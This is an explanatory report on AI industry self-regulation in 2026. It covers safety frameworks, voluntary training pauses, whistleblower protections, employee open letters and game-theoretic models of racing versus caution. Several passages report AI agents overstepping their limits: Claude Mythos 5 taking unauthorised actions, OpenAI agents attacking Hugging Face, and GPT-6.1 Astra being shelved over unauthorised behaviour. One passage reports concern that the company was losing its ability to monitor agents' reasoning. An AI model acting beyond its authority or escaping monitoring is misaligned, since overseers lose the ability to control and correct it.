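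Some of the promised safeguards may also have been unachievable. The research institute RAND describes the highest security level, meant to stop the world's most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach the thresholds that call for protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without halting development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. A company in that position has a strong motive not to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, and Karnofsky felt that this pressure was distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. His observation supports the rewrite, but it also gives outsiders reason to distrust any threshold that a company applies to itself.

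The timing looks suspicious because, that same month, Anthropic had found it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The old policy had two such thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the company then had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy kept only a version of the higher threshold, and Anthropic no longer promises to make that case. However, Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year, so the Opus 4.6 result can't have been the original cause.

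GovAI's researchers disliked the update at first and then came round to it. They had three main worries:

- Without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. A company that breaks a pledge to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report admitting to high risk.
- Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding anything in return.
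- If the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic's own argument calls for stronger regulation, and in March its efforts to obtain it seemed to lag behind. It has since drafted a federal bill.

GovAI, however, points out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind its competitors, or kept it and used the exception, which would have rewarded the company for understating the additional risk from its own models. GovAI prefers an honest statement of what the company will do. This is a convincing defence of Anthropic's candour, but it also means that for more than two years many people trusted a promise the company might not have kept.

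### The pauses and delays of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic repeated that a pause by a single company would mostly give the lead to whichever company kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Over the next six months, Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their own work.

| 2026 | What the company did | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some work on Astra and some training, and kept its largest planned run on hold | A threshold in its framework, and the July attack on Hugging Face |
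| Summer | Anthropic paused risky parts of its training for several weeks | Incidents |
| September | OpenAI paused training again | Incidents |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns among its researchers; mainly discretion |
| By 30 November | Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on its successors | Discretion |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Discretion |

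Only OpenAI's August slowdown is clearly linked to a written threshold, the Critical level for cyberattack, but the framework didn't specify how long a pause should last or which training runs it should cover.

Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents that the company reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic's framework, which has no threshold for cyberattack, did not require the pause. OpenAI's second training pause, in September, also came after its agents misbehaved.

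It is less clear whether OpenAI's framework influenced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout because its researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. None of OpenAI's thresholds measures whether a model stays within its instructions. However, a model with dangerous abilities also needs safeguards against acting on its own, so the framework may have played a part. Either way, OpenAI gave up a product launch, which is stronger evidence of restraint than a well-written policy.

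Anthropic moved pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

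Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead in that time. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but it gives no sign that investors objected to the delay.

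The delay is in tension with what Anthropic said in February and June about slowing down alone. The two positions are compatible if a short delay does Anthropic little harm and a long pause would lose it the lead, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But in that case, Anthropic's argument against acting alone applies to long pauses and doesn't rule out shorter delays, which it could have promised in its policy but didn't.

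In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's actions as "first steps" towards voluntarily following a framework, rather than as rules, and calls them "steps which we hope to formalize over time". The framework is his own outline for future legislation, not the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic is acting to some extent as if a law already existed.

An earlier promise suggests how much a commitment could change before companies carry it out. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. OpenAI matched the commitment, and by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry on his blog thezvi, calls the commitment excellent but says it has not been fully met in practice. In his account, the companies let evaluators in but withhold some access to protect their intellectual property.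 Anthropic kept its promise in part, but it is hard to say exactly which part because the phrase "employee-like access" doesn't specify what an evaluator may see.

### How much could anyone have predicted?

An official who read OpenAI's framework in July 2026 to forecast the rest of the year could have correctly predicted that a model near the Critical level would bring stricter safeguards and some delay. She could not have predicted how long the delay would last, or that OpenAI would later shelve a model for exceeding its authority.

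Anthropic's framework would have helped her less. Its firm promises to delay depend on where its competitors stand, and Amodei did not cite competitors as a reason for the November delay. She might even have predicted no delay, because the policy explains at length why a careful company shouldn't slow down alone.

Anthropic did more in 2026 than its framework required, and it deserves credit for that. But competitors and governments can't plan around restraint that depends on a company's discretion. A competitor willing to match Anthropic's caution can copy a six-week delay once, but it can't tell what would lead Anthropic to delay again. A government can't treat the delay as a safeguard, because Anthropic alone will decide in January whether it has made enough progress to resume.

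Writing the new steps into the Responsible Scaling Policy would help only a little. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change at any time, and the board approves it after consulting the company's trustees. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its obligations under California's law. Mowshowitz objects that this gives the company one set of promises for the law and another "for real". Steps written only into the voluntary policy would be easier to predict than announcements in an essay, but Anthropic could still withdraw them, as it withdrew its pledge to pause.

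A rule that outsiders could rely on would have to state what triggers a delay, what must improve before work resumes, and who confirms the improvement. OpenAI's rule for models at the High level states the trigger clearly, but it describes the required improvement only in general terms and leaves confirmation to OpenAI. For the six-week delay, Anthropic has so far published only a date and said it intends to do better.

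## What can whistleblowers and open letters achieve?

When a company alone judges whether it has kept its safety commitments, its employees are the people most likely to notice a breach. Outsiders can test a model after release, but they rarely see models that are still in training or used only inside the company. California's safety law does little to change this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for models in internal use. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state.

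A worried employee can blow the whistle or sign an open letter with others. Whistleblowers reveal facts that nobody outside the company knows. An open letter usually contains no secrets, and its influence depends on who signs it.

### The gap in ordinary whistleblower law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law. If a company skips a test it promised in a voluntary framework, that may be legal, so an employee who reports it could lose her job for revealing confidential information. Securities law helps if the company has misled its investors, but a company can develop a dangerous model without misleading them.

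A dispute at OpenAI brought the problem to public attention in 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. The law gave Kokotajlo little protection, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

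In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
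- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

The letter can't have caused OpenAI's retreat, which came a few weeks earlier. The letter may have had more influence on legislators. California's SB 53, which has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, also restricts contracts that silence employees and requires large companies to have an internal channel for anonymous reports, but it doesn't protect employees who go to the press.

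### Who has protection, and for what

The table compares three laws and the main federal proposal. All the American rules apply specifically to AI developers, while the European Union extended a general whistleblower directive to cover its AI Act.

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Any employee, for breaches of the act; only staff with safety duties, for dangers that break no law | A breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or certain colleagues with power to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
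| European Union | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities or the European AI Office; the public in limited cases | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Whistleblowers under older state law, and staff responsible for catastrophic risks | Breaches of law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Public bodies under the older law; an internal channel at large developers | In force since 1 October 2026 |
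| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security failures, breaches of federal AI-related law, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager | Pending |

California's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, has two levels of protection that are easy to miss. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects any employee with a California contract who reports a breach of it. For dangers that break no law, the act protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear who fits that description. A safety tester presumably does, but a software engineer who finds the same problem may not. Amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors. The San Francisco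 Public Press argues that the law's dense wording makes its protection look much broader than it is.

The danger must also reach the act's threshold for a catastrophe. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but all the harm must come from a single incident, and the model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The employee doesn't have to prove the danger, but she needs reasonable cause to believe it exists. California also lets employees who win a lawsuit recover their lawyers' fees, which makes suing more affordable.

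The European rules cover more kinds of worker but a narrower range of complaints. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the directive protects contractors and suppliers, though some member states may be late in applying it to AI. The AI Office has its own reporting tool, which accepts reports of activities that endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust as well as breaches of the act, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. However, protection from retaliation requires a contract under EU law and, under the directive, reasonable grounds to believe that there has been a breach. An American employee who sends the AI Office a tip may therefore have no European protection if her employer dismisses her.

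Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). The act forbids frontier developers to adopt any rule or contract that lets them punish the protected employees, and requires them to tell staff about these rights, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It uses California's computation threshold, but only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must set up an internal reporting channel (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

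The federal bill would give safety staff and other employees the same protection. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025 (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). An employee who wins her case could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. She would have six years to file a claim, but she would get no reward for reporting, unlike some whistleblowers in finance.

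The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, reports that a coalition of 22 groups supports it. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

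### An engineer discovers a skipped test

Suppose an engineer at a large developer learns that colleagues are using a new model to write the company's software. The company promised in its published framework to test for dangerous abilities before any such use, but nobody has run the tests. The engineer maintains computer clusters and has no safety duties.

In California, an engineer's protection for reporting a skipped safety test depends on which document promised the test. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the framework they publish under the act, so skipping a test that the framework promises is a violation any employee can report. But a company may make the promise in a separate document. Anthropic, for instance, keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it uses to comply with California's law. If only a voluntary policy promises the test, skipping it breaks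 no law, and the engineer would have to argue that skipping it creates a specific and substantial danger. That is hard to show without the test, which was meant to find out whether the model was dangerous. The act probably doesn't let her use this argument anyway, unless she is responsible for safety incidents. A colleague on the testing team could report the same facts with better protection.

She also has to tell the right person. SB 53 covers a report to her manager or the attorney general, but not one to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. The act reserves the anonymous internal channel for covered employees, so she probably has no right to use it. If her colleague on the testing team used it, the company would have to update him every month and inform its officers and directors, except any he had accused, at least once a quarter, according to Tech Policy Press. This may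 be too slow. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than a month after its first warning about the model. At that pace, a board that gets quarterly reports could learn about a skipped test after the model's release.

If the engineer worked in Dublin under an Irish contract, she could take her claim to the AI Office. It promises to confirm receipt within 7 working days, to say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and to report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Since August the AI Office has also had the power to demand documents and access to a model (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so it could check her claim. But the AI Act mainly governs models that companies place on the European market, and it may not cover a model used only inside the company.

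Connecticut law would help her least. Its rules for frontier developers consist of whistleblower protections and reporting channels, so skipping a test doesn't in itself breach them, and her job doesn't qualify her for the protection for safety staff.

The federal bill would cover her in any job, even as a contractor. She wouldn't have to prove a violation, but she would need to reasonably believe that she was reporting a security failure, a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a specific danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill doesn't cover reports of state AI law violations. The skipped test could therefore violate SB 53 without counting as an "AI violation" under the federal bill. They also warn that the bill may not protect evaluators a company hires to test its models.

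Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that much will depend on how California interprets its law. A broad reading of "covered employee" would solve part of the engineer's problem. Until a court or the attorney general adopts that reading, she would need a lawyer before she could safely report what she learned.

### Dismissals since 2025

The public disputes so far don't fit the statutes well. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company in a California court in 2026. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present his findings on the safety of its chatbot Grok. Kim says he warned executives that releasing Grok without proper guardrails "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts. xAI dismissed him more than three months before SB 53 took effect, but he can try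 to use older whistleblower law because he ties safety to unlawful conduct. These are one side's allegations, and xAI had not commented when the article appeared.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, use the case to illustrate how hard it is to prove retaliation. An employer can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal, and it usually holds the evidence about its motives.

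The best-known case began around 1 October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside organisation that examined the attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believes he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

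OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A company has secrets to protect, including details of attacks its models can carry out. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the researchers disclosed, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

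SB 53 might protect Korbak's warnings to his superiors, if he had reasonable cause to see a catastrophic danger. It doesn't protect conversations with METR, which isn't a public authority. This gap is awkward because OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators learn a great deal by talking to staff, and staff will say less if they think these conversations could get them fired. The researchers warned of this in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that models need to be kept open to monitoring.

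Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers got Congress's attention only after losing their jobs. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with dire warnings about AI also attracted lawmakers' interest, according to KJZZ. He could speak as a former employee, but could no longer see from the inside what the company did.

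Nobody outside government can yet count the whistleblowing cases that don't become public. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised figures on reports from covered employees each year from January 2027. Those figures will give a first idea of whether employees use the law.

### Four letters about AI risk

Signing an open letter is less risky than whistleblowing, because the letter rarely discloses anything confidential and each signatory is one of many. Four letters on catastrophic risk have attracted the most attention. The 2025 statement is about superintelligence, which means AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks.

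| Letter | Demand | Addressee | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pause Giant AI Experiments", March 2023 | Pause the training of models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months | All AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories refuse | Eventually more than 30,000 people, including the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk |
| "Statement on AI Risk", May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Nobody in particular | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
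| "Statement on Superintelligence", October 2025 | Prohibit its development until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe, and strong public support | Nobody by name, though only governments could enforce a ban | More than 800 people at launch, including Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development | The US government | More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies at launch |

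The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised the first and third letters, and another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, organised the second. "Pacing the Frontier" is unusual because its signatories were building the technology themselves. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and numbered 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). They wanted the US government to help build the means to slow down if this ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

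Every demand in the table except the extinction statement's either requires government action or asks for it if companies don't act. The reason is competition. An employee who thinks her company can't safely slow down alone has little to gain from asking it to, so she may ask the state to slow everyone down instead. These letters came from the company side, or from researchers and public figures close to it, but they are often attempts to get governments to act.

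### What followed them

To credit a letter with a change, one would want to see that the change came after the letter, that the people who made the change mentioned the letter, and that they weren't already moving toward that change.

The pause letter did not achieve its main demand. No major company announced a six-month pause in response, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time, but he didn't present this as a concession and criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI the same year. The letter did have a smaller, traceable effect in April 2023, when a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act cited it in their call for a world summit on AI.

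Governments were already working on AI policy when the extinction statement was published. The White House had invited the heads of leading AI companies to a meeting on 4 May 2023, almost four weeks earlier, and it announced their voluntary commitments in July. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met three of the executives who signed the statement six days before its publication, and he announced an AI safety summit in June. Because the same executives were talking to governments and signing the statement, the two influences are hard to separate. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, did quote the statement in her annual address that September. The statement was a single sentence that named no policy, and its main effect was probably that politicians could discuss extinction without sounding eccentric.

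No country is known to have banned superintelligence since the October 2025 letter. By November 2026, Crowell & Moring listed such a ban among the ideas with growing support from both American parties. But the attack on Hugging Face, dozens of other incidents, and an election in which AI was a major issue all happened between the letter and that report. Any of these is more likely than the letter to have caused the growing support, though the letter may have supplied a ready-made proposal.

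"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two related bills came before the letter, so they were not responses to it. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), on 21 July Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before deployment, and on 23 July two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the attack prompted the House bill. The attack probably also led many employees to sign the letter.

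Altman, too, pointed to the attack, saying it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training and that the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter more plausibly influenced what executives were willing to say. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within about a day. Six weeks later, Amodei called his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which closely echoes the letter's title. Executives who propose a slowdown have to worry about how their staff will react, and the letter showed that many employees would support one. Mowshowitz made a similar point in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on his blog thezvi, where he counted 1,224 signatures and was hopeful partly because such a letter could gain so much support. Lau and colleagues report that a revised House bill, still in preparation in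 November, would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. This is the closest match in Congress to the employees' concern, but it falls well short of an international system for slowing down.

### Signatures without sanctions

The recipient of an open letter can ignore it. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive in 2026 to reject classified military work, and Google made the deal anyway. The signers were well under 1% of the workforce.

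In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 95% of the company's staff signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation, and threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within days. The letter succeeded because the threat of mass resignation was credible. It also weakened the board that was supposed to supervise the chief executive, so employee power doesn't necessarily favour caution.

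Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who covers AI risk, thinks companies fear that their staff will conclude they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people (*Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). This makes sense for researchers with rare skills, but much less for employees a company can easily replace. Staff also need to know that colleagues at other companies will stick to the same position. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees addressed this in a letter about military AI, written to create "shared understanding and solidarity" between rival companies, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies later reached agreements with the Pentagon. A petition would carry more weight if its signatories pledged to resign under stated conditions, but none of the four letters on catastrophic risk included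 such a pledge.

Critics also complain that the demands are vague. Almost anyone can support developing "tools", and the extinction statement made no specific request. However, vague wording allows people who disagree about policy to sign the same text. The pause letter specified a model and a minimum period, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not comply. Two months later, their chief executives all signed the extinction statement. A broad letter can show that a concern is widespread, but others still have to write specific rules.

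Companies can also use a letter to look responsible while committing to little. Anthropic endorsed a letter calling for government help in pacing AI, but its draft federal bill would make government orders to stop training expire after 45 days, a power Wiblin criticises as very hard to use. OpenAI endorsed the same letter and dismissed three safety researchers two months later. The usual reply is that a public endorsement gives critics a standard to hold the company to, and critics used OpenAI's endorsement that way in October. In Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the campaigner Shaunna Thomas contrasted Altman's public support for slowing down with the dismissal of people hired to keep AI safe. OpenAI stood by the dismissals.

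## When does self-regulation hold up under competition?

Competition explains much of what AI companies have and haven't promised. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause, as did the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" when they turned to the US government. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when this worry about competition is justified and what would remove it.

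### Two games

Suppose two companies must each choose between racing and being cautious, which means slowing down until their safeguards are ready. The table gives their payoffs in two versions of this choice. Each payoff is a single number that combines everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and its own fear of a catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
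|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other is cautious | Racer 4, cautious company 0 | Racer 3, cautious company 0 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company whose rival is cautious gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. Racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both were cautious. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or insincere. The payoffs already include their fear of a catastrophe, which is one reason they are so low when both race.

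Racing gains a company exactly 1, so an expected penalty above 1 makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If inspectors detect a quarter of all breaches, the fine must exceed 4 (0.25 × 4 = 1), which is the most a company can win in the game. If they detect half, a fine above 2 is enough. Better inspection therefore lowers the fine needed, which is useful because a company can't pay more than it owns.

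The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though each could catch a hare alone. Joint caution is worth 4 to each company, while racing against a cautious rival is worth only 3, perhaps because the winner would be left with a model it can't control. A company that expects its rival to be cautious now prefers caution too. If it expects the rival to race, it will still race, because racing is then worth 1 and caution 0. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the companies trust each other to be cautious.

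The numbers also imply a minimum level of trust. Let *q* be the probability that the rival is cautious. Caution is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, so caution is better when *q* is above one half. Credible public commitments might create that much trust without any fine, but this gets harder with more companies. Each of the five main American developers has four rivals, and if one racer is enough to remove the benefit of caution, all four must be cautious. Assuming that they decide independently, each must be about 84% likely to be cautious, because 0.84⁴ is roughly one half.

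Companies can remain cautious even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play repeatedly and can see each other's moves. For example, a company might gain 1 by racing in one round, then lose 2 in every later round because its rival races from then on. With these payoffs, caution is the better choice if the company values each round more than a third as much as the one before. The argument fails if a single round can decide the outcome, which might happen if recursive self-improvement let a leader pull so far ahead that its rivals could no longer respond.

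### Which game are AI companies playing?

In July 2026, Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma because signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" from four companies said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any developer from slowing down alone. Anthropic's position in June sounded more like a stag hunt, because the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

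In September, rivals appeared to share this view. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed variations of Dario Amodei's pacing proposal within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). But Musk's endorsement was three words long, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither he nor Altman backed the full plan.

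Endorsements like these can't show which game the companies are in. In both games a company does better if its rival is cautious, so even a company that intends to race has a reason to speak well of caution. Actions that set a company back, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week training delay, give a rival better evidence than posts by the companies' chief executives.

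Amodei believes that a company can also change the payoffs for everyone, through what he calls a "race to the top". A company shows that a responsible practice is workable, the practice attracts talented staff and customers, and competitors copy it to avoid losing them. In his November essay, he gives an example from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". In the prisoner's dilemma above, a reward of more than 1 for being cautious would have the same effect as a penalty of more than 1 for racing.

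The only evidence for this effect on recruitment is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz suspects on thezvi that some candidates name a safety practice mainly to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's appeal. He also objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards a safety standard that he considers woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that his method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The method also favours practices that recruits and customers can see, such as a published policy or a team of outside evaluators, over careful monitoring of a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

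Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks self-regulation can hold up under competition. In September he wrote that every developer has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace and can act on its own, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months for safety and security without asking competitors to do the same. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his reasons, which are that users won't want agents that ignore their instructions, companies are liable for harm, and trust will increasingly distinguish one product from another. He also supports independent evaluators and recommends using most computing power to serve customers instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

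This argument is good for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files, but much weaker for catastrophic risk. The victims of a biological attack may not be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker, and the damage could far exceed the company's assets. Its owners would bear only part of the loss, so they have too little reason to prevent it. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that liability should stay in place but can't ensure safety alone, and that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

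In October, when Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown. By then Meta was too strong for its competitors to ignore. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reports that the testing firm Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity, and that Meta planned to spend $145 billion in 2026, mostly on computing power. She calls Meta a possible "weakest link", because a slowdown limits frontier development only as much as its least willing participant allows.

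Whether self-regulation holds up under competition probably depends on how long the slowdown lasts. A company that delays a model by six weeks loses some of its lead, but it may gain trust and avoid an embarrassing incident, so the payoffs can resemble a stag hunt or even the situation Zuckerberg describes. If the company delays for a year, a rival that keeps going could take most of the market, and the payoffs would look like a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits this pattern: it delayed its own training for weeks at a time, but asked for coordination and government help with a broader slowdown. Meta's delay of several months fits less well, although it involved the release of a single product.

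### How competition law gets in the way

The obvious way out of a prisoner's dilemma is a binding contract under which companies pay a penalty for racing. In the United States, such a contract might be illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few types, such as agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause may fall into this category, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

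Even a court that weighed benefits and harms might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument as an attack on the policy of the Sherman Act itself. A case about AI companies would be new and have far higher stakes, so a judge might be more sympathetic. But the companies' lawyers must consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general can also sue when federal officials choose not to.

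The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. In a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines how competition law affects such cooperation, and his later article compares three versions of the scheme:

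- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the companies sign a pausing agreement with each other, they risk automatic condemnation.

Features such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause reliable, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement exists. Competition law therefore obstructs the private penalties that would solve a prisoner's dilemma, though companies can still build the trust that a stag hunt requires by making separate public commitments.

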